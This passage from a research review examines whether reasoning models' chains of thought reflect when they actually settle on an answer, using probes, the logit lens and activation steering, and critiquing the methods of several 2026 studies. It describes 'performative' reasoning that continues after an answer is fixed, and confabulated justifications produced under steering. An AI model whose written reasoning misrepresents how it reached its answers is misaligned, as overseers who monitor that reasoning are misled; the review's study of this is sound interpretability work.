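| Perhaps | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
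| recount | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The attention probe's score for C is 0.83 × 4, or about 3.3. A plain average of the evidence would be 0.8, and a linear probe applied only to "recount" would detect no evidence for C.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that no single activation carries the answer throughout a long run. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain that each activation contains information from earlier text, but in compressed and filtered form. Pooling activations across positions can recover information that any one of them has lost. It also takes little computation while the model writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a way to update an attention probe at each new token without repeating the whole calculation.

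Pooling changes what the timing means, though, because a reading at token 500 covers tokens 1 to 500. The reading can favour C because of the activation at token 40, even if the activation at token 500 contains no information about C. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the model can also attend to token 40 when it processes token 500.

Boppana and colleagues used the random-label probe to check that the attention probe was not solving the questions itself. This check is weaker than it seems, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe trained on them should score at chance, however capable it is. A probe trained on real labels might still combine information that the model had not yet combined, or respond to an option that the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines the second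 problem.

Probes that read a single position can sometimes predict the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small nonlinear network to adjust one activation, then applied the model's own output matrix. On the simpler of their 12 tasks, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer. In another task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted and passed 90% only after the last digit, as one would expect if the model had to do the counting in its text.

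### Comparing activations with an outside reader

To find out what the text revealed, Boppana and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read it and infer after each paragraph which option the first model would choose. They instructed Gemini to look for signs of a preference rather than solve the question, and to return "N/A" if there was no clear sign. They also forced the first model to answer at the same points.

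They measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. They plotted average accuracy against the share of the reasoning completed, fitted a smooth curve to each method, and averaged the difference between the slopes:

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the reasoning, and the reader's from 35% to 95%. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and the result is 0.45. If the probe rises from 40% to 90% and the reader from 20% to 70%, both slopes are 0.50 and the result is zero, although the reader is 20 points behind throughout. A value near zero therefore means that the two improve at about the same rate, but there can still be a constant gap between them.

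| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU largely performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its activations already strongly favour an answer. They consider the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, more genuine. The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1, but for gpt-oss-120b the value on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the value on MMLU.

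The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained on MMLU and were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Their lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the contrast, since forced answering involves no training and shows the same pattern. Forced answering also addresses Dalton's objection that a probe's answer may not be the one the model would give. When the two methods gave different answers early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU runs, the forced answer was right more often than the probe's.

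The reader, however, works under stricter rules than the probe. It may not use its own knowledge of the question and must decline when it sees no clear sign, while the probe always picks an option and can use anything in the activations. On an easy question, a model would often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice just by working out the answer itself, without seeing any of the reasoning. The gap on MMLU therefore shows that the text had not yet indicated a preference, but some of the probe's success may come from how predictable the answers were.

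Two of DeepSeek-R1's runs illustrate the difference. On a question about a historical term, the probe gave B more than 90% from the start. Its reading stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question was what a print command without brackets would output in Python 3. The probe favoured B, which would be right in Python 2, until the model wrote at step 38 that Python 3 has different syntax, and the reading then moved sharply to C.

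### Smaller models

If easy questions produce more performative reasoning, smaller models should show less of it on the same questions, which are harder for them. Boppana and colleagues tested this on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The best probe's average accuracy on MMLU was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and reader was also smaller in these models, particularly in the first half.

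Some of this may be due to the probes. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes at many layers failed altogether, and Boppana and colleagues suspect a training problem. Forced answers from these two models also became less accurate in the second half. The researchers suggest that an unfinished calculation may have misled the model, as in Dalton's addition problems.

### Backtracking and changes in the probe

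Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If they did this while the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, the hesitation would look like a habit of style. Gemini labelled every step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. A run counted as high-confidence if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish.

| Model, on MMLU | High-confidence runs | Such steps per 100, high-confidence runs | Such steps per 100, other runs |
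|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The paper's abstract states that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in runs where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The table supports a weaker claim, since the steps still occur about half as often in high-confidence runs. Difficult questions could also produce both hesitant text and uncertain probe readings without either causing the other.

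Within runs, reconsiderations did not consistently follow jumps in the probability of the leading answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20% and checked whether the model reconsidered in the next ten steps. On MMLU, gpt-oss-120b did so 59% of the time after a jump and 35% of the time otherwise, but on GPQA-Diamond it reconsidered less often after a jump. DeepSeek-R1 also reconsidered more often after jumps on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the window or the size of the jump altered the results considerably. A written "wait" is therefore a poor marker of when the preferred answer changes.

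### Stopping when the probe is confident

Unlike commitment time, a probe's confidence is available while the model is still writing. Boppana and colleagues tried stopping the reasoning as soon as it passed a threshold and taking the probe's choice as the answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers' own online summary of *Reasoning Theater* gives the results at a threshold of 95%:

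| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The number of tokens saved depends on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 80%, stopping early saved half of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. The 100.8% figure for retained accuracy amounts to about one extra correct answer on 157 questions, so it isn't evidence that stopping early improves accuracy.

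### The logit lens at each step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, compares activations with text in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on seven sets of questions. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to get the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer or a close variant had appeared in the reasoning.

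agreement = steps where the lens and the text give the same result / all steps

Here is an invented run on the train question in which the model correctly answers B:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens probability of the correct answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Lens above 0.3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer in the text so far | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

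The two match at steps 1, 5 and 6, so agreement is 50%, and the lens is three steps ahead.

Across all models and tasks, agreement averaged 61.9%. It varied much more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Average agreement | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.78 | 0.695 to 0.812 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.75 | 0.508 to 0.896 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.486 to 0.871 |
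| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 0.68 | 0.495 to 0.914 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.526 to 0.738 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.128 to 0.916 |
| ProsQA (finding a path through linked facts) | 0.27 | 0.044 to 0.365 |

Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the overall average by less than 0.003. The other two choices, the string match and the use of the correct answer, can matter far more.

If the model in the invented run had begun by copying out the options, the string match would have found "1 hour 35 minutes" at step 1. Agreement would have risen to 83%, and the text would have appeared one step ahead of the lens. If the model had instead written "95 minutes" at step 5 and the expected wording only at step 6, agreement would have fallen to 33%, and the lens could have appeared four steps ahead. Sarfati and colleagues used a language model to compare answers because exact matching makes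 both kinds of error.

Early matches may explain why, on MMLU-Pro, the answer appeared in the text before the lens detected it. In a MATH-500 example, Qwen2.5-14B derived an inequality whose last number was 16, the correct answer. The lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 only at the next, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

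Tracking the correct answer is misleading when the model is wrong, a problem shared by Dalton's definition of commitment. In the train trace from the first section, where the model settled on C, this method would put agreement at 67% if the lens gave the same probabilities for B. It would count tokens 80 and 100 as agreement because neither the lens nor the text had reached B, and it would miss C's lead. In a separate test on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, Llama-3.1-8B initially got none right, yet its agreement was 0.779. Much of that agreement may reflect the absence of the correct answer from both the lens and the text. This doesn't inflate every average, since two models, including Llama, had higher agreement in correct runs than in wrong ones.

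Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, which gave the same result at about three-quarters of steps. At nearly all the others, only Patchscopes produced the correct answer. The lens may therefore date commitment too late, although Patchscopes can add computation of its own.

Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the lens and the text disagreed and the lens probability changed by less than 0.02. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed to an answer. But a step also fits the definition if the probability stays at 0.01 after an early string match. In a follow-up on 314 runs, the average probability during confabulated steps was 0.85, which supports their interpretation for those runs. Across the full set, however, about 85% of confabulated steps came from runs in which the lens was not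 recorded as leading the text by at least two steps.

### Removing the answer and replacing the text

Li and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took the direction d that the output matrix associates with the correct answer's token, scaled to length 1, and subtracted a multiple of the activation's component along it:

new h = h − α (h · d) d

If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), an α of 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the component along d. An α of 10 gives (−27, 4), which reverses that component and makes it nine times as large. The researchers tried α values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for whichever changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ProsQA, where 55% of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, no more than 10% of any model's answers switched.

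These results show that the direction affects the output, but they provide little evidence about when the model decided. Pushing hard against a word's output direction can prevent the model from writing that word whether or not it has already chosen it. Some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer, such as "ump", and a garbled output can count as a switch from right to wrong.

In the donor-text test, Li and colleagues changed the reasoning instead. In 1,733 runs, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a confabulated step in another run, then had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. They conclude that the model ignores the text of confabulated steps. But the effect varied widely by task. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points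 on tracking swapped objects and fell by 8.8 on PrOntoQA. Also, because the rest of the reasoning stayed in place, including any later statement of the answer, replacing even a useful step might do little harm.

In a related test on 2,088 runs, the model was right 7.8 points more often when they cut its reasoning at a confabulated step than when they cut it at a random one. But they chose the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so the higher accuracy is unsurprising.

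### Two different gaps

Both studies describe a gap between the model's internal state and its text, but they measure different things:

| | Boppana and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tracked | The eventual answer | The correct answer |
| Internal reading | Trained probe over all positions so far | Logit lens at the end of each step |
| Text reading | Another model looks for a preference | String match |
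| Result | Difference in how fast two accuracies rise | Share of steps that match |
| A larger gap gives | A higher number | A lower number |

The 38.1% left after subtracting 61.9% from 100% isn't comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 0.417 on MMLU. Agreement also doesn't measure whether the text or the lens is ahead, so a run in which the text leads by three steps can score the same as one in which the lens leads by three.

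The studies seem to disagree about the effect of difficulty. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on easy questions. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task. That result depends on ProsQA, which the models could almost never solve without reasoning. The correlation was +0.09 when this task was excluded.

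## Does a readable answer mean that a decision has been made?

When a probe predicts the eventual answer halfway through the reasoning, it is tempting to conclude that the model has decided by then. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The probe succeeds on questions outside its training data.
2. Its success comes from the activations, not from a pattern that the probe itself memorised.
3. It reads the model's choice, not a property of the question or a word the model is about to write.
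4. The model uses this information to produce its answer, and the choice will not change.

Testing on new questions settles only the first premise. Experiments have found cases in which each of the others fails, and researchers use five controls to check for them:

| Control | What researchers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Train the same probe on randomly reassigned labels | An assumed chance level that is too low |
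| Control task | Give each word a random label that never changes, and train the probe to predict it | A probe so flexible that it can memorise almost anything |
| Text-only baseline | Predict the answer from the text, without activations | An answer that the text already gives away |
| Rival target | Train the same kind of probe at the same position to predict the next option the model will name | A reading of the next word instead of the eventual answer |
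| Causal test | Change the activations and check whether the answer changes | Information that the model does not use |

Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of three options a reasoning model would mention next. Guessing should give 0.33, but a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.43 because models tend to discuss options in order. The researchers therefore excluded this experiment from their main evidence.

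### Patterns that the probe memorised

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label in every sentence. Unlike the random labels that Boppana and colleagues used, these follow a rule that also holds in new text. A probe can therefore score well on new sentences, but only by memorising which word has which label.

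selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is nearly as accurate on arbitrary labels as on real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

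Control tasks are also limited, because a high score on random labels may not come from the probe alone (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022). If an activation clearly identifies its word, for example, even a modest probe can learn that word's random label.

### Answers that the text gives away

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read a conversation, reason, and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. They compared a probe on its activations with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen "speak" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "silent" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

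Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664 and the text-only classifier scored 0.631, so the words of the conversation could account for nearly all of what might look like an early leaning. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, which shows that the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

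The late rise is harder to interpret because the baseline used the conversation but not the reasoning, and by the end of the reasoning the model may have written down its decision. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at this point may recover the text the model has just produced. They also sampled only four positions within the reasoning, in 196 cases.

Even crude features of a problem can predict whether a model will be correct as accurately as a probe can. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write logical conclusions and used probes to predict whether these would be correct. For predictions made before the answer, a baseline of four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred to other problems better than any probe.

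A probe can seem to detect a plan when it is relying on the same kind of shortcut. Xu and colleagues could predict early on how long a model would reason when its task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. But the reasoning gets longer as the sequence of digits does, and the sequence is in the question. Early predictions were poor when the length of the reasoning depended instead on the path between two points in a network.

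If a label always coincides with some feature of the question, analyzing the activations can't show which of the two a probe has detected. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning, each taken from a different set of questions. The probe was right every time, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed information about the question set, the number of options and the response length from the activations. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But the question set and the type of reasoning matched exactly, so removing information about one necessarily removed information about the other, and the experiment can't show whether the model distinguishes the two.

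### A word about to be written

Suppose the model in the train example writes "Could it be (A)? No, that is too short." Just before it writes "A", its activation must contain whatever the remaining layers need to produce that letter, even though it then rejects A. A probe that detected only upcoming words could likewise find C just before the model writes its final "(C)".

Han and colleagues first showed how closely a probe's success can depend on this. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate answer appears once and in the same role, so that the wording doesn't identify the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles after writing out its reasoning. A small linear-style reader, applied to one activation at a time, tried to predict its eventual answer at positions around the point where the conclusion first named it:

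| Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

The score at 16 tokens is no better than guessing. The later fall in the score is also hard to explain if the reader detects a settled decision, although the model could keep that decision at an earlier position and return to it when needed.

To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They kept only runs that ended in the right answer and in which the model had not yet named it. The next candidate at this position is wrong and the eventual answer is right, so the two always differ. They trained the same kind of reader twice, once to predict the next candidate and once to predict the eventual answer. They call this method emission-controlled probing.

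The targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, guessing the eventual answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a reader that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, these levels are 0.20 and 0.25. The emission gap subtracts the appropriate level, averaged over the puzzles, from each accuracy:

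emission gap = [accuracy for next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for eventual answer − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, with 353 positions, the published accuracies give

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The reported gap is 0.696. Rounding can explain the difference, and so can the way Han and colleagues summarised three training runs of the reader. Each accuracy is the median across the three runs, while the gap is the median of the gaps calculated within each run.

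The reader could therefore identify the next candidate almost perfectly, but it scored barely above chance on the eventual answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.575. In Qwen, the pattern also appeared before the last layer, with the next candidate readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards and the eventual answer not clearly readable at any layer tested.

A low score for the eventual answer could also mean that the reader was too weak to find it. To check this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to each activation at different strengths and retrained the reader. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at 3%, compared with 0.221 with nothing added. The reader could evidently detect a fairly weak signal of this kind. But the model may represent its answer in a different form, which this test doesn't cover.

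A larger reader didn't help at the one point where it was tried, before the reasoning began. The largest of the four readers memorised 95.9% of its training answers, but none of the four did clearly better than chance on new puzzles.

### How far ahead an answer is readable

Xu and colleagues could likewise predict only a short way ahead in tasks that require several steps. In the network task, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop, just as it did only after the last digit in the digit-counting task. When they tried to predict the words of the reasoning itself, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally declined further ahead.

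The answer unsurprisingly becomes readable late in the counting task, because the last digit can turn an even count into an odd one. If the model writes a running total, an outside reader could also tell the answer as soon as the total includes the last digit.

On questions about everyday and academic knowledge, Xu and colleagues' probe did better than guessing early on, but it was correct less often than the model was when answering without reasoning. They interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

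Han and colleagues also found that the answer was readable early on academic questions, which reversed their own main result. They tested Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, using an attention probe that drew on all earlier positions. They included every position in the reasoning where the next option letter to appear differed from the eventual answer, and measured how far the probe improved on always guessing the most common letter:

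| Target | Improvement at layer 22 | Improvement at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter mentioned | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Eventual answer | 0.628 | 0.576 |

The eventual answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing, so part of the difference may reflect an easier target. But the probe beat the baseline by 0.402 even at positions before any option letter had appeared, so it was not just copying letters from the text. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was not solving the questions itself. However, a classifier that saw only the question might have predicted some of the same mistakes.

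The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the opposite pattern on DecisionDepth, also showed the eventual answer more strongly on MMLU in a later exploratory test, at the more reliable of the two layers tested. Han and colleagues tried to repeat the MMLU method on DecisionDepth, but their probes for the next mention did not train reliably. They stress that this failure is not evidence that the information is absent.

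### Information the model does not act on

An answer can be readable and still not be the one the model gives. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a baseline that measured how many words the conclusion shared with the premises. Even the difference between the model's scores for yes and no separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. Yes usually had a smaller lead over no when the conclusion was invalid, but the model was so biased towards yes that it always scored higher. Treating the probe's output as the model's decision would therefore give the wrong result for most of the 600 invalid conclusions.

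During reasoning, too, a model's activations can contain the information needed to reach one answer even though the model settles on another. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a chain of thought into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. In one arithmetic problem, the full reasoning ended in 80, but with some of its activations copied into the second prompt, the model gave the correct answer, 48.

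A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered grammatical properties about equally well whether or not a model's task required them. Only a causal test, such as steering, can address this, and it is easy to conclude wrongly from such tests either that the model uses the information or that it doesn't.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe to predict from the first reasoning step whether a solution would be wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a classifier given the text of that step. Changing the activations did little to improve the answers, and they conclude that the signal is not causal. However, an equal blend of the original activations and those from correct solutions reduced one model's accuracy to zero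 by making its output incoherent. An intervention this disruptive can't show whether one particular signal matters. Removing a single direction is more precise, but, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues, it doesn't test whether the information is necessary, because the same information may survive in other directions.

Han and colleagues came closest to testing the upcoming word and the eventual answer separately. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the activation from just before it named a different candidate. The model then named that other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its eventual answer changed in 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without a replacement. The effect on the next mention is unsurprising, because the activation before a word must contain the information used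 to produce it. The stability of the eventual answer is more informative, but the test was exploratory, and they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

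## Is the answer already fixed before reasoning begins?

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's choice from its activations before it writes any reasoning. This has worked for simple yes-or-no questions and for decisions about whether to use a software tool, and shifting the activations along the direction used for the prediction often changed the choice. The early signal is better described as a leaning than as a fixed decision, because contrary reasoning could overturn it. In a harder task, the activations added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the prompt's wording.

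### How activation steering works

To build a steering vector for a yes-or-no question, researchers record the activation at the end of the prompt in many runs and sort the runs by their eventual answer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation in runs that end in yes − average activation in runs that end in no

They then give the model new questions and add a multiple of the vector to its activations at a chosen layer:

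new h = h + αv

The strength, α, is positive for a push towards yes and negative for a push towards no. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. The vector is then (2, −1). A strength of 1 turns the average "no" activation into (3, 1), the average "yes" activation. A strength of 4 turns it into (9, −2), which is far from both averages.

The vector can also serve as a probe, because an activation that points in a similar direction probably comes from a run that will end in yes. Steering with the vector tests whether the early signal influences the answer. If it doesn't, adding v should change the answer no more often than adding an unrelated vector of the same length. Researchers need this comparison because adding any large vector can disrupt a model enough to change its answer.

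### Yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Every prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". They read the activation at the final colon, built a probe vector from 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. They randomised whether A or B stood for yes, so a general preference for one letter could not explain the probe's success.

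These are the results across the five models. The accuracy gains are averages, and the other columns give the lowest and highest model:

| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning (percentage points) | AUROC of the probe before reasoning | Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers changed when the reasoning implied the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
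| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Judging statements about sport | 9.4 | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues attribute this to the model working out those answers in its text. However, reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, whose answers were much easier to predict in advance.

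The last two columns come from 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. Most answers stayed the same when dots replaced the reasoning, but the model could have worked out easy answers as it gave them rather than choosing them beforehand. The final column is good evidence that the answer isn't fixed. For anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, yet a chain of thought that implied the opposite changed the answer more than half the time in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later reasoning can overturn them.

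For the steering test, they used questions that the model had answered correctly and the layer where the probe worked best. They added the vector at every token after the prompt and raised its strength in steps of 2, up to 20. They report that this flipped the answer in more than half of cases. A model reduced to guessing between two options would also change about half of its correct answers, so that rate would mean little by itself. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the steering vector, leveled off at about 50%. The steering vector flipped more answers than the random vectors in every model, most clearly in the two largest. Most of the sweeps stopped before the maximum strength because the outputs no longer contained a readable answer.

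Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged the reasoning in runs that had flipped to a wrong answer. It checked whether the reasoning contained false statements and whether the conclusion followed from it. In a random sample of 200 runs:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation: false statements that support the wrong answer | 47 | "Telling on people" is whistleblowing, so it is appropriate |
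| Non-entailment: true statements, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 40 | Limes are the cheapest fruit, so "limes is the cheapest" is implausible |
| Hallucination: false statements, and the conclusion doesn't follow | 108 | A passage about wishing to be disabled that contains the invented word "choyevness" |
| Sound reasoning | 5 | (probably errors by the judge) |

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model could still reason, because it had to choose false statements that fitted the new answer. This is plausible for those 47 runs, but more than half of the sample had both faults, as one would expect if steering had disrupted the model more generally.

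The researchers suggest that the vector may represent a property of the statement, from which the answer follows, rather than the answer itself. When they applied the model's output step to the vector, they found some general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than labels like "yes".

### Whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar test on two models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a request and usually a list of tools, such as a weather lookup function. The model reasoned and then either called a tool or replied without one. The prompts came from When2Call, a benchmark about when a tool call is appropriate, and from BFCL, which the researchers assembled from two sets of requests, one that the tools could fulfil and one that the tools could not.

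Before the first reasoning token, the best probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end. The drop might mean that the answer was no longer fixed, or it could reflect a limit of the probe, which read only one position at a time.

In more than 80% of runs, the probe predicted the same choice before the reasoning began as it did at the end. The prediction at the end almost always matched what the model then did, so the early prediction was wrong in up to a fifth of runs.

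Esakkiraja and colleagues steered 100 new examples in each direction, at three strengths. These are the shares in which the model's action changed:

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
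| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The control was a vector of similar size that separated true from false statements in a set of logic puzzles. It changed no decisions in any model or benchmark. This suggests that the flips depended on the vector's direction and weren't ordinary variation between runs. But the control tested only one unrelated direction, and Cox and colleagues' random vectors had a considerable effect on their models.

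In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered toward a tool call, it noted the same mismatch but reasoned that the function must be the right one, and set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992. When steered against the call, the model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, cited the lack of a named state as a problem, and asked for more details.

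Steering usually made the reasoning longer, whether or not it changed the action. When Qwen3-4B was steered away from tool calls on When2Call, its average reasoning length grew from 537 to 741 tokens in runs where it dropped the call, and from 208 to 477 in runs where it still made the call. But when steering towards a tool call did not produce one, the length stayed at about 157 tokens.

Two other models compared Qwen3-4B's steered and unsteered responses on When2Call. When steering induced a tool call, both judges agreed on a category in 58 runs, and they found invented facts or assumptions in 53 of them. When steering suppressed a call, they agreed in 27 runs, and in 18 of those the main change was longer and more hesitant reasoning. The model's tendency to justify an imposed choice therefore depended on whether steering induced or suppressed the call.

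### What a push can show

The steering strengths in these experiments were large. As the worked example shows, a strength of 1 moves the average activation for one choice onto the average for the other. If the researchers applied their published formulas without rescaling the vectors, even the weakest push in the tool experiment was four times that size. A push this strong can create a preference the model didn't have, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model had already decided. A weak push can be just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' steering, for example, moved the log-odds but almost never changed the answer.

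The timing of these interventions is also a problem. Cox and colleagues read the early signal at the last token of the prompt but added their vector only at later tokens, including the ones that stated the answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from the vector changing the answer words directly. Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. Neither experiment changed the early signal alone. A more direct test would change only the activations at the end of the prompt and then let the model reason without further intervention.

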